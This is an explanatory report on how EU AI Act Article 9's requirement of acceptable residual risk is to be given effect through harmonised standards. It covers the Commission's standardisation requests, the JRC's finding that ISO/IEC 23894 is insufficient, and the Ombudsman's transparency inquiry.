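# The European Commission and the Joint Research Centre on acceptable residual risk under Article 9 of the AI Act

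## What Article 9 requires and how a standard gives it effect

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a small number of practices and places its most detailed requirements on "high-risk" systems, those that can pose serious risks to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as software that sorts CVs for recruiters, credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, exam scoring, and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery. The requirements apply to the provider, meaning the company or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name.

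One of these requirements, in Article 9, is a risk management system. The article allows for some risk to remain after the provider has put safeguards in place. Under paragraph 5, this residual risk must be such that it "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall. The article does not set a level at which a risk becomes acceptable or specify who makes the judgement. In practice the first judgement falls to the provider, who runs the risk management system, but only the last two paragraphs of Article 9 mention providers, and neither concerns acceptability.

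To fill this gap, a technical standard could set a level of acceptable risk, such as a ceiling on how often a recruitment tool may wrongly reject qualified applicants. It could instead set risk acceptability criteria, which are the tests a provider must apply before accepting a residual risk, with or without numbers. Or it could prescribe only a process for each provider to draw up its own criteria. Each option leaves the provider more discretion than the one before.

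### Article 9 step by step

Article 3 of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The Act does not define harm or hazard. *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024), a slide deck by European Commission officials, gives the usual product-safety meanings, in which harm is injury or damage and a hazard is a potential source of harm. In a recruitment tool, skewed training data could be the hazard and the rejection of a qualified applicant the harm. These terms come from work on machines and medical devices, and they fit less well when the harm is discrimination without physical injury.

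The European Commission's *Article 9* reproduces the official text, consolidated to 27 July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires providers to establish, implement, document and maintain a risk management system. Paragraph 2 describes this system as a "continuous iterative process" that runs throughout the AI system's life and is regularly reviewed. The provider first identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the AI system for its intended purpose. The provider then estimates and evaluates the risks from both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". It must also evaluate other risks revealed by data from post-market monitoring, the tracking of a system once it is in use. Finally, it adopts "appropriate and targeted" measures.

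Paragraphs 3 and 4 qualify these steps. Paragraph 3 limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through the system's development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. A danger that arises entirely from how an employer organises its hiring may therefore fall outside the article, however serious it is. Because measures taken to meet one requirement for high-risk systems can affect another, paragraph 4 requires the provider to consider their combined effect, aiming to minimise risks while "achieving an appropriate balance" in implementing them.

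Paragraph 5 contains the acceptability requirement and then ranks the available measures. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through adequate design and development. It must then add mitigation and control measures, where appropriate, for risks that design cannot eliminate. Last, it must give deployers (the organisations that use the system) information and, where appropriate, training. When choosing measures, the provider must also consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer, and the likely context of use. The ranking is familiar from product safety, and the Commission's slides use the traditional labels: safety by design, protective measures and information for safety.

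Feasibility and acceptability are separate tests under Article 9. A provider might do everything technically feasible and still be left with a risk that is too high, in which case the system does not meet Article 9. The text does not settle whether a provider must make a further design change that would reduce a residual risk that already looks acceptable. On a literal reading it must, because the duty to reduce risk by design is limited only by technical feasibility and contains no exception for risks that are already acceptable. The reference to an "appropriate balance" in paragraph 4 gives some support to a less demanding reading.

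Article 9 also leaves some doubt about which risks the acceptability judgement covers. The measures in paragraph 5 address risks identified in the first step of paragraph 2, which refers only to intended use. Foreseeable misuse appears in the second step. Yet the ranking of measures in paragraph 5 applies to risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2", which includes all the steps. The wider reading, which covers misuse, seems better because there would be little reason to evaluate the risks of misuse and then ignore them, but a standard could usefully settle the question.

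Paragraphs 6 to 8 require the provider to test the system, both to find the right risk management measures and to show that the system performs consistently and complies with the other requirements. The provider may test at any point in development, and in real-world conditions where the Act permits this, but must test before the system goes on the market or into service. Paragraph 8 requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to the intended purpose. For a CV-sorting tool, a metric could be the difference in wrongful rejection rates between women and men, and a threshold could be the largest difference the provider will allow at a stated level of confidence. The provider must set both before running the test, so that the results cannot influence what counts as a pass.

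These thresholds are the closest thing in Article 9 to a numerical requirement, but the Act does not set values for them. It also does not expressly link them to paragraph 5, so even when a system passes its tests, someone must still judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Paragraph 9 requires providers to consider whether the system is likely to have an adverse impact on people under 18 and, as appropriate, on other vulnerable groups. Paragraph 10 allows providers that already run a risk management process under other EU law, such as makers of medical devices, to combine it with the one Article 9 requires.

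### From legal requirement to technical standard

General wording of this kind is normal in EU product law. Since 1985, under what became known as the New Approach, EU legislators have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards. Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act set the essential requirements for high-risk systems. A harmonised standard is a European standard, written at the Commission's request, that gives these requirements technical detail.

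Two private organisations, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC), draft the standard. In June 2021 they set up a joint technical committee for AI, JTC 21, whose experts join through national standards bodies. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said that it issues the request, monitors the work and assesses the finished standard. Seven of its officials are registered with JTC 21 as observers and counsellors. They attend meetings and explain the law, but do not vote or draft. The Commission said it has no power to interfere in a standard's technical content, provided that the standard follows the proper procedure and matches the legal requirements.

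If the assessment is favourable, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Only this citation gives the standard legal effect. Under Article 40(1) (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*), systems that conform to a cited standard "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the requirements, to the extent that the standard covers them. An annex to each standard maps its clauses to the articles of the Act, showing which requirements the presumption covers.

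The presumption is rebuttable. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, it shifts the burden of proof, so that public authorities have to disprove conformity. Without a cited standard, a provider has to defend its own reading of "acceptable", but if it has followed a cited standard that covers paragraph 5, an authority that disagrees has to show why the provider still fell short of the law.

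Using a harmonised standard is voluntary. A provider may meet Article 9 by other means and demonstrate compliance itself. However, certain sectoral laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. If such a product contains a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitute for them, covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

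That substitute is the common specification, a set of technical rules that the Commission may adopt under certain conditions, according to the European Commission's *Article 41*. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission wrote that it was not planning any at that stage. It would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that failed its assessment, and it might issue guidance to cover the delay. National governments and the European Parliament can formally object to a standard even after it is cited, and the Commission may then keep the reference, restrict it or withdraw it.

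### The requests of 2023 and 2025

The Commission first requested AI standards on 22 May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal. It did so in Implementing Decision C(2023)3215, which standards catalogues list as M/593. CEN and CENELEC can decline such requests but accepted this one. The original deadline was April 2025.

The request now in force is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), numbered C(2025)3871 and catalogued as M/613. The Commission said the request had to reflect the Act as finally adopted, and that in September 2024 CEN and CENELEC had reported "significant delays" in the work. The list of standards stayed the same, with risk management first among ten areas. The new deadline was 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the decision, and the request expires on 28 February 2027.

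Secondary sources disagree about the status and date of this second request. iTeh's catalogue entry, *M/613*, carries the label "Amd 1 to M/593", and the Commission itself has called the 2025 text an amended version. Legally, it replaces the 2023 request, which Article 4 of the decision repeals. Some accounts place the change in January 2025, but the Commission adopted the decision on 23 June 2025, so any text from January must have been a draft. The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief written shortly after the Act's adoption in 2024, had already described an update as "in preparation".

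CEN and CENELEC missed the August 2025 deadline too. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that the Parliament's research service last updated on 21 October 2026, records both missed deadlines and lists no later extension or replacement. It reports that the requested standard on quality management came out in October 2026 and that the others, including the one on risk management, were still in development. An amendment to Article 40, in force since 27 July 2026, obliges the Commission to request further standardisation work "without undue delay" for products that must satisfy both the AI Act and a sectoral law. The amendment leaves the 2025 request in place. That request will lapse at the end of February 2027 unless the Commission extends it, even if the risk management standard is not ready.

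### When the obligations apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, citing the late arrival of standards as one reason. The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in products already subject to outside assessment. Article 9 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the sectoral laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

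The requirements apply to systems on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly after that date. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

The 2026 regulation kept the wording of Article 9 but allowed exceptions. Where a sectoral law for an Annex I product gives equivalent or higher protection, the Commission may limit the application of specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. By 1 August 2027, it must also publish guidelines on combining risk management under the Act with existing sectoral processes.

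### How much weight each document carries

The Commission has addressed the standard in several kinds of document, which differ in authority. The Act ranks above all of them. Next is the 2025 request, a formal decision that contains the terms against which the Commission will assess the finished standard. The reply to the Ombudsman officially states the Commission's position but creates no obligations for providers. The Commission sent it on 12 February 2026, according to the European Ombudsman's follow-up letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

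Publications of the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, rank below that. JRC researchers have analysed existing AI standards and found one of them, the international risk management standard ISO/IEC 23894, unsuitable for the Act. They also helped the Commission review the drafts from JTC 21 in February 2025. Their reports are expert advice from inside the institution and a good guide to its thinking, but the JRC does not decide which standards the Commission cites. The slides of May 2024, which two officials, one of them from the JRC, presented before the Act had entered into force, rank last.

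In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission describes the requested standards as covering "Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43" of the Act, which would leave out risk management (Article 9). But the 2025 request names Article 9 and devotes a separate passage to it. The request is the legal act, so it takes precedence, and the omission in the reply is best read as a slip.

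## Why the JRC found ISO/IEC 23894 insufficient

JRC researchers found that ISO/IEC 23894 did not meet the needs of Article 9, chiefly because it deals with risks to the organisation that applies it, whereas Article 9 deals with risks to the people an AI system affects. It had been an obvious candidate for the risk management standard the Commission wanted. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in February 2023, three months before the first request. It adapts to AI the guidelines in ISO 31000, a general standard on how organisations manage risk.

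### Two definitions of risk

ISO/IEC 23894 takes its definition of risk from ISO 31000, and that definition differs from the one in the AI Act.

| | AI Act | ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of risk | The combination of the probability of harm and its severity | The effect of uncertainty on objectives |
| Outcomes that count | Harmful only | Harmful or beneficial |
| Interests at stake | People's health, safety and fundamental rights | The organisation's objectives |
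| Who decides how much risk to take | Not specified | The organisation's governing body |

The ISO definition of risk includes the possibility that sales of a company's new AI product will be above or below its forecast, whereas the Act's definition covers only possible harm.

ISO itself uses both definitions. In European Commission slides from May 2024, Tatjana Evas, an official in the Commission's digital department (DG CNECT), matched the Act's definition with ISO Guide 51, which concerns safety, and contrasted it with "effect of uncertainty". ISO/IEC 23894 states in a note that some standards use "risk" only for potential negative outcomes, for example in safety, and that the difference "can often cause confusion". It adopts the management definition, while EU product law uses the safety one.

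ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), describes the purpose of risk management as "the creation and protection of value". Its principles help an organisation manage "the effects of uncertainty on its objectives", and any organisation can customise the guidance to its own context. The governing body, such as a company's board, defines the overall risk appetite, meaning the amount of risk the organisation is willing to take. Management then identifies, assesses and treats individual risks. If a provider applied this arrangement to Article 9, an "acceptable" residual risk would be one that its own board was willing to take.

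### The JRC's findings

The JRC's most detailed published comments on ISO/IEC 23894 date from January 2023, when the standard was still a draft. They appear in *AI Watch* (Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues, 2023), which mainly reviews eight documents from the IEEE, an engineering association that also writes standards. Two experts independently assessed each IEEE document against the articles of the proposed AI Act, then met to agree on ratings. In a second round, other experts compared the most relevant IEEE documents with related ISO/IEC work. They considered ISO/IEC 23894 only in this round, so it received a written assessment but no score.

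The reviewers found ISO/IEC 23894's process of identifying, analysing and evaluating risks "overall, in line" with Article 9(2), and they considered its examples and its list of AI risk sources useful. But they objected mainly that the standard offered guidance on "risks faced by organizations", did not seem intended for developing a particular product, and contained little that an assessor could check.

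The reviewers also listed elements of Article 9 that the draft lacked. It did not cover in detail how the different requirements for high-risk systems interact, and it did not define the scope, procedures and metrics for testing. It also lacked "communication and treatment of residual risks", the part of Article 9 that contains the acceptability requirement. The reviewers expected a new European standard to fill these gaps.

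To supply the missing product focus, the reviewers suggested drawing on IEEE 7000, a standard for turning ethical values into design requirements that developers can trace and test. But IEEE 7000 focused mainly on the early stages of design. It was also neutral about which values to build in, so the reviewers wanted any European version to give priority to health, safety and fundamental rights.

A second report, *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act*, followed on 17 May 2023, five days before the Commission's first request. In it, Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues (2023) compared the standards that JTC 21 was considering with the requirements in the legal text. They concluded that the international standards partially covered those requirements and that JTC 21 already planned European standards for many of the remaining gaps. To help close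 the gaps, they suggested other existing standards where possible, or additions to the scope of future European ones.

Soler Garrido and colleagues describe their analysis as independent. It may have been independent of the standards bodies, but it was not independent of the Commission. Its authors included five JRC researchers and three people, Evas, Antoine-Alexandre André and Salvatore Scalzo, whom the January report had thanked as colleagues from DG CNECT. Their involvement makes the analysis a better guide to the Commission's thinking but less useful as an outside check on it.

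Both reports also predate the final Act. According to André's *Standardisation work in support of AI Act*, Parliament voted on its position in June 2023 and negotiators reached a political agreement that December. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a legal analysis of Article 9 written while the law was still a proposal, recommended clarifying that the article aims to reduce individual, collective and societal risks, not only risks to the provider. The adopted article refers expressly to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, which makes the JRC's objection to an organisational standard stronger than it was in 2023.

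By May 2024, the JRC had condensed its criticism to four points. In his part of the European Commission slides, Josep Soler Garrido, the lead author of both reports, listed areas where ISO/IEC standards were misaligned with the Act:

- their objectives and terminology, including the definition of risk
- their focus on organisations, with little attention to products
- their reliance on guidance, with few requirements
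- gaps in their technical coverage of the Act's requirements

The list covers both ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, but the points do not apply equally to both. The complaint about guidance applies mainly to ISO/IEC 23894, which has "guidance" in its title. ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements, and organisations can obtain certification against it.

The JRC wrote of partial coverage and misalignment. *AI Cards* (2024), a paper on documenting AI risks, uses stronger language, reporting that both standards "have been found insufficient" for the Act. The paper still uses them to work out what information providers should record.

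### The argument step by step

The case against using ISO/IEC 23894 for Article 9 rests on four claims:

1. Article 9 requires providers to manage risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.
2. ISO/IEC 23894 helps organisations to manage risks to their own objectives.
3. A risk that is small for an organisation can be grave for a person.
4. Guidance without requirements cannot support a presumption of conformity.

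The argument depends heavily on the third claim. Organisations often do not suffer in proportion to the harm they cause, so it matters whose risk they measure.

Suppose a welfare agency develops its own AI tool to detect fraud, so the agency is the provider. The tool checks 100,000 claimants and wrongly flags 200 of them, and the agency stops their payments for two months while it investigates. The errors cost the agency €300 each in staff time, or €60,000 in total, while the tool helps it recover €2 million from real fraud. Measured against the agency's financial objectives, the errors are a minor cost of a successful project. But a wrongly flagged claimant must answer an accusation of fraud and may fall behind on rent, go into debt or lose their home.

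Under the Act's definition, the €2 million does not reduce the risk. Each claimant has a 0.2% chance of being wrongly accused, and the harm may be severe. If the agency had bought the tool from a software company, that company would be the provider, and the errors might cost it nothing unless the agency complained or ended the contract.

The two definitions can lead to opposite decisions. For the agency, undetected fraud is also a risk. It could reduce that risk by making the tool more sensitive, but a more sensitive tool would probably accuse more innocent people. An organisation could therefore follow ISO/IEC 23894 conscientiously and increase the risk that Article 9 requires it to reduce.

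The JRC's objection that ISO/IEC 23894 contains only guidance is separate from its objection that the standard does not focus on risks to people, and fixing one would not fix the other. In its 2024 brief, the JRC wrote that documents containing only guidance and recommendations "cannot be used for presumption of conformity". A document made up of suggestions contains nothing definite to conform to.

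### Two objections

One objection is that an organisation can make protecting people one of its objectives, so that harm to a claimant would also count as a risk under the ISO definition. ISO/IEC 23894 gives this reading some support. It advises organisations to talk to diverse groups about harms and benefits, to consider risks to "the organization, individuals and societies", and to examine how AI systems can affect fairness, privacy and human rights. It also tells them to take account of legal requirements on AI, which for a provider in the EU would include Article 9.

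This shows that the standard is compatible with Article 9, and the JRC had already said much the same about the standard's basic process. However, the organisation applying it still chooses its own objectives. One welfare agency might treat a wrongful accusation as a serious failure in itself, while another might count only the cost of correcting it, and both could say they had followed the guidance. The January report by Soler Garrido and colleagues raised a similar problem with IEEE 7000. That standard's process works with different sets of values, so a provider can apply it successfully without addressing the risks the Act is concerned with.

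Another objection is that Europe has already adopted the standard. JTC 21 took it over as EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024, which CEN approved on 12 February 2024. BSI's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2024), the British edition, reproduces the notice that CEN and CENELEC approved the text "without any modification". National standards bodies had until August 2024 to make it a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones.

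But the letters "EN" show only that CEN or CENELEC has adopted a text, and do not bring the presumption of conformity. The European edition changed nothing, so it has the same definition of risk as the original and likewise lacks requirements.

Providers can still use ISO/IEC 23894. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which sets out a method for checking systems against the Act, links the tasks in Article 9 to clauses of that standard and several others. This is a sensible way to organise the work while the harmonised standard is unfinished, but providers must still show for themselves that they have met Article 9.

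### The decision to write a separate standard

European standards bodies usually prefer to work with their international counterparts. In slides from 2024, Danish Standards, which runs the JTC 21 secretariat, referred to an "international first" principle under the Vienna Agreement, the cooperation agreement between ISO and CEN. JTC 21 followed this approach in some of its other work, developing standards on logging and transparency in parallel with ISO/IEC, which took the lead.

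According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), JTC 21 declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO/IEC "due to the specificities of the European context". The newsletter does not explain these specificities, but the JRC's objections are probably part of the reason. A committee dashboard from August 2024 lists the adopted ISO/IEC 23894 as published and a separate European standard, "AI Risk Management", as still being drafted.

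The European Commission gives a similar explanation for quality management in its FAQ. It says that it prefers international standards but requested a new one because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the Act. This reasoning would apply equally to ISO/IEC 23894, though the published criticism of that standard comes mainly from the JRC.

The JRC brief notes that creating a standard from the ground up can take a long time, and the missed deadlines support this. The drafters still used the international work. BSI's *AI Risk Management*, the page on which the British standards body presented the proposal for the new standard, describes a plan to compare ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 with Article 9 and write new text wherever they fell short. The proposal covered risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but still listed organisations among those that could be affected.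 The May 2026 draft excludes risks to organisations.

### Whose risk, and how much

The JRC's finding establishes whose risk counts under Article 9, but not how much of that risk is acceptable. Even if everyone agreed that the relevant risk in the welfare example was a 0.2% chance of a wrongful accusation with severe consequences for the claimant, one provider could accept that risk and another could reject it. The Act's definition of risk would not show which provider was right.

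The finding rules out using an organisation's own risk appetite to decide what risk is acceptable. ISO/IEC 23894 allows this, which makes sense when the organisation bears the consequences itself, but not when they fall on claimants who had no say in the decision. Something else must replace risk appetite, and the JRC's criticism of the ISO standard does not provide it. Under the proposal for the European standard, the standard would provide methods for determining whether a provider's measures lead to "an acceptable level of risk", but the proposal did not state a level. By September 2024, according to ETUC, the JTC 21 working group responsible for the standard had set up a separate group to work on risk acceptability.

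## What the Commission expects the standard to specify

The Commission has asked for a standard that covers everything in Article 9, including the judgement that residual risk is acceptable. It has not said how much risk is acceptable, or whether the standard should give providers tests for deciding this or let them write their own. The JRC has been slightly more specific, calling for "key criteria", though mainly in connection with testing.

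### Level, criteria or process

A standard could fix a level of acceptable risk, give criteria for judging whether a risk is acceptable, or prescribe a process for setting those criteria. The choice makes a large difference in the case of the welfare agency's fraud tool, which wrongly accuses 200 of 100,000 claimants. The clauses in this table are hypothetical.

| | Possible clause | Result for the fraud tool |
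|---|---|---|
| Level | A benefits system may wrongly accuse at most 1 claimant in 1,000. | It fails, with 2 in 1,000. |
| Criteria | A provider may not accept a risk to someone's basic income if a human check before payments stop would remove most of it. | It fails if such a check would work, whatever the agency thinks of the risk. |
| Process | Before testing, management must write down how much risk it will accept, and why. | It passes if the agency wrote down 5 in 1,000. |

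These options overlap. Criteria can contain numbers, and any standard on Article 9 needs a process because the article describes one. The important question is whether the standard contains more than a process. With the process clause alone, an agency that accepted 5 wrongful accusations per 1,000 claimants would comply with the standard. If the Commission had cited that standard as covering paragraph 5, an authority that objected would have to overcome the presumption of conformity.

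In EU product law, legislators are supposed to set the level of protection. The European Commission's slides of May 2024 quote its handbook on product rules, the Blue Guide, according to which "the legislation has to set the levels of public protection objectives". A standard would then only have to show how to reach the level set by law. But Article 9 sets no level, and the slides do not address this. They reproduce the ranking of measures in paragraph 5 but omit the sentence on acceptable residual risk.

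### Risk management in the 2025 request

The European Commission set out its technical requirements in Annex II of its *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025). Section 2.1 covers risk management in four sentences. It calls for specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements" of Article 9, repeats the Act's definition of risk, and describes risk management as a continuous process throughout the system's life. It does not set a level of acceptable risk, and the term "residual risk" does not appear in the decision.

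Acceptability is one of the elements of Article 9, so a standard that omitted it would not meet the request. However, a clause requiring each provider to decide what risk it will accept would arguably cover that element as well as a clause setting a numerical limit. JTC 21 could also leave acceptability uncovered and say so in the standard's Annex Z, which links clauses to articles of the Act and must identify any legal requirement that is only partly covered. Providers would then get no presumption of conformity on acceptability, but leaving that gap would be hard to reconcile with the word "comprehensively".

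In section 2.6, on accuracy, the Commission does ask for levels. It wants standards to establish, "where justified", tools and metrics for measuring accuracy against "suitably defined levels" for certain AI systems. Section 2.1, on risk management, doesn't ask for levels of risk, but this is weak evidence that the Commission deliberately left them out. Eight of the ten sections, including 2.1, use the same formula about covering all elements of an article, and the accuracy section is an exception.

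Annex II also contains general requirements for all the standards. The one that comes closest to addressing acceptability is that standards must be effective in ensuring that high-risk AI systems "do not pose unacceptable risks to important Union public interests". This counts against a standard that prescribes only a process, because a standard that lets providers accept any risk after following the steps cannot ensure that their systems pose no unacceptable risk. But the requirement applies to the whole set of standards, so those on data or accuracy could help meet it. It also includes no test for distinguishing unacceptable risks from acceptable ones.

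The European Commission also requires "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. These are for checking whether a provider has complied with the standard, and are distinct from risk acceptability criteria. An assessor can verify that the welfare agency wrote down a limit of 5 in 1,000 before testing and that the tool stayed within it, without knowing whether 5 in 1,000 is tolerable. A standard that prescribed only a process could therefore meet this requirement.

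Standards must also take account of the state of the art, meaning a stage of technical capability "accepted as good practice in technology". Drafters could turn this into an acceptability criterion, for example by forbidding providers to accept a risk that good current practice would reduce. This would rule out careless work but measure only what engineers can achieve. If even the best fraud detectors flag many innocent people, a tool that performs as well as they do could still be too dangerous to use.

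Levels of acceptable residual risk would be easier to set in rules for particular sectors, since an error rate that is tolerable in exam scoring may not be tolerable in surgery. The Commission permits such rules but does not require them for risk management. Where a standard cannot address each intended purpose, it must at least cover a range of technical solutions that providers can assess for their own systems.

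The request allows JTC 21 to say more about acceptability. The committee may define terms that the Act leaves undefined, such as residual risk, as long as the definitions do not contradict the legislators' intent. It may also draw on international standards, but only if they are compatible with the Act's purpose, approach and definitions. This rules out ISO/IEC 23894's definition of risk in terms of an organisation's objectives.

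### Changes since the 2023 request

The Commission replaced the whole of Annex II in 2025. Its *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025), circulated that January, explains that the adopted Act was clearer about the essential requirements than the proposal had been. For risk management, the main change is that Section 2.1 now ties the standard to the final wording of Article 9, including the wording on acceptability. The first request could not do this because it predated the adopted Act.

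The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022) gives some idea of the other changes, though it is an imperfect guide to the request adopted five months later. Even the deadline changed between the two, from January to April 2025. The draft's general requirements began with minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The 2025 requirements begin with the Act's wider objectives, which combine the uptake of AI with a high level of protection for public interests, including democracy and the rule of law. The draft already called for objectively verifiable criteria, and a footnote defined the state of the art in almost the same words as in 2025.

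The conditions for using international standards became stricter. The 2022 draft allowed CEN and CENELEC to adopt ISO and IEC standards if they adapted them to EU law. Under the 2025 request, harmonised standards "should not be based on" international ones unless these are compatible with the Act, and compatibility requires consistent definitions. The JRC published its criticism of the ISO/IEC approach between the two versions.

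The European Commission's January 2025 draft said that, under EU product law, harmonised standards must provide "a guaranteed level of protection" on the matters that the essential requirements cover. The decision adopted that June does not contain the phrase, but the Commission used nearly the same words in its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman to describe what it will check.

If a "guaranteed level" means that every provider following the standard reaches the same minimum, a standard that lets each provider choose its own limit would not guarantee a level. But the phrase may have a weaker meaning, because the guarantee concerns the essential requirements, and Article 9 requires only that someone judge the residual risk acceptable.

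In the January draft, the Commission also acknowledged that this was the first attempt to write detailed specifications for high-risk AI on the model of product safety law, particularly for risks to fundamental rights. There was no established level of acceptable residual risk to copy, which may help explain why the Commission did not provide one.

### The JRC's brief of October 2024

In its brief of October 2024, the JRC wrote that standards on risk management should state explicitly which processes providers must follow and which "outcomes" they must achieve, but need not prescribe specific safeguards for every AI system. The standards should also set "key criteria and priorities" for providers to apply, for example when testing their safeguards. The JRC suggested harmonised standards under other product safety laws as a reference, with additions to cover software and fundamental rights.

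The JRC also wants providers to document that they have identified and addressed all relevant foreseeable risks, and to show by testing that their safeguards work, using suitable "metrics and thresholds". In the welfare example, one safeguard might be a caseworker's review of each case before payments stop. The agency would count wrongful suspensions with and without the review and compare the results with a threshold.

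The brief does not say who should choose the threshold for risk, but its comments on accuracy suggest an answer. In them, the JRC accepts that a standard may be unable to prescribe thresholds for every system, and it wants requirements that make the chosen thresholds "demonstrably appropriate and effective" in meeting the Act's objectives. If a risk management standard took the same approach, the agency could choose its own limit but would have to justify it against criteria written by others.

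On a more demanding reading, the "outcomes" the JRC mentions are properties of the finished system, and the standard would state what the safeguards must achieve, such as a residual risk below some limit. The brief gives this reading some support by calling for a focus on products and for requirements "that AI systems must meet". The Commission's 2025 request similarly describes harmonised standards as "performance-based".

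On a more modest reading, an outcome is whatever a step in the process must produce, such as a complete list of risks, a set of test results or a reasoned decision. The JRC asks for assurance that providers have identified and addressed risks, but does not require the remaining risk to fall below a limit. It also expects some flexibility in how providers apply general requirements to particular systems. Its passage on risk management does not mention residual risk or acceptability.

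The modest reading fits the text better, but it still requires more than a process. The JRC lists criteria separately from processes and warns against requirements that are "overly abstract or open". A clause that told providers to set their own acceptability criteria, without saying what those criteria must take into account, would be very open. The brief therefore supports putting criteria in the standard itself, though the JRC does not say that they must govern the decision to accept a risk, and it presents its points only as ones that drafters "may consider".

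### How the Commission will assess the standard

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said that although it can use outside consultants to assess standards for other laws, it will rely on its own AI Office, with support from the JRC, for the AI Act. The AI Office and the JRC will check whether each finished standard offers the guaranteed level of protection and complies with the request.

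The Commission carried out one such review in February 2025, when about a dozen officials from three units of DG CNECT and from the JRC examined all the draft standards. The main problems they found concerned the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The reply does not give findings for individual standards or mention acceptability.

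Officials later had another chance to comment on the risk management draft. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), JTC 21 finalised the draft in December 2025 and submitted it to the Commission before the public enquiry, when anyone may comment.

For the final assessment, the European Commission will use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC, which it also used in the February 2025 review. Several of the criteria in the checklist bear on acceptability:

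- The standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- It should avoid interpreting legal requirements or repeating them unsuitably.
- Its tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way.
- Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, and not the company's competence or resources.

All of these are hard to satisfy at once. Two providers that set their own limits could reach opposite conclusions about the same fraud tool, which looks like room for arbitrary choices. But if the standard sets the limit, JTC 21 will have decided what "acceptable" means in Article 9, and that looks like interpreting a legal requirement. Criteria that guide the provider's judgement without fixing a number are probably the easiest to defend on both points. The rule about product properties is awkward for any standard on this subject,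 because a risk management system is something a company runs rather than a property of its product.

StandICT.eu's catalogue entry for the draft standard, *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, states that the draft specifies no acceptable levels of risk but requires providers to establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability". This could leave too much room for arbitrary choices, depending on how far the draft constrains those criteria.

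The Commission may not interfere in the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements, so it matters whether acceptability is a technical question. Measuring wrongful accusations is largely technical, but how many to tolerate is a question about people's rights, and the answer affects whether a system meets Article 9.

The Commission could therefore object to a lax or missing limit without exceeding the role it describes. In its reply, it accepted that it must monitor the work in detail and confirm that finished standards comply with the law, as the EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016). It has not said whether it regards the level of acceptable risk as technical content.

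### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The Ombudsman's inquiry began after Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, complained that the process for developing the AI standards lacked transparency and that a few large companies dominated it. These objections are stronger if the standard sets levels or criteria for acceptable risk, because the committee's experts will then have helped decide how much risk other people must bear. If the standard prescribes only a process, providers will make most of those decisions.

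On the balance of interests in JTC 21, the European Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire, which indicated that more than half of the committee's experts came from civil society, public authorities or academia, or were independent. But the Commission has no official statistics of its own, and the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. Small Business Standards, an association representing small companies, chairs the working group responsible for the risk management standard.

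The Commission also defended keeping the drafting confidential. It argued that harmonised standards become part of EU law only once it cites them in the Official Journal. Until then, it said, the public has no overriding interest in seeing drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, and the Commission must refuse access to protect the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied with the written reply alone, and in April 2026 she asked for a meeting to discuss, among other things, whether the Commission had legal means to require more transparency from the standards bodies (Anjinho, 2026).

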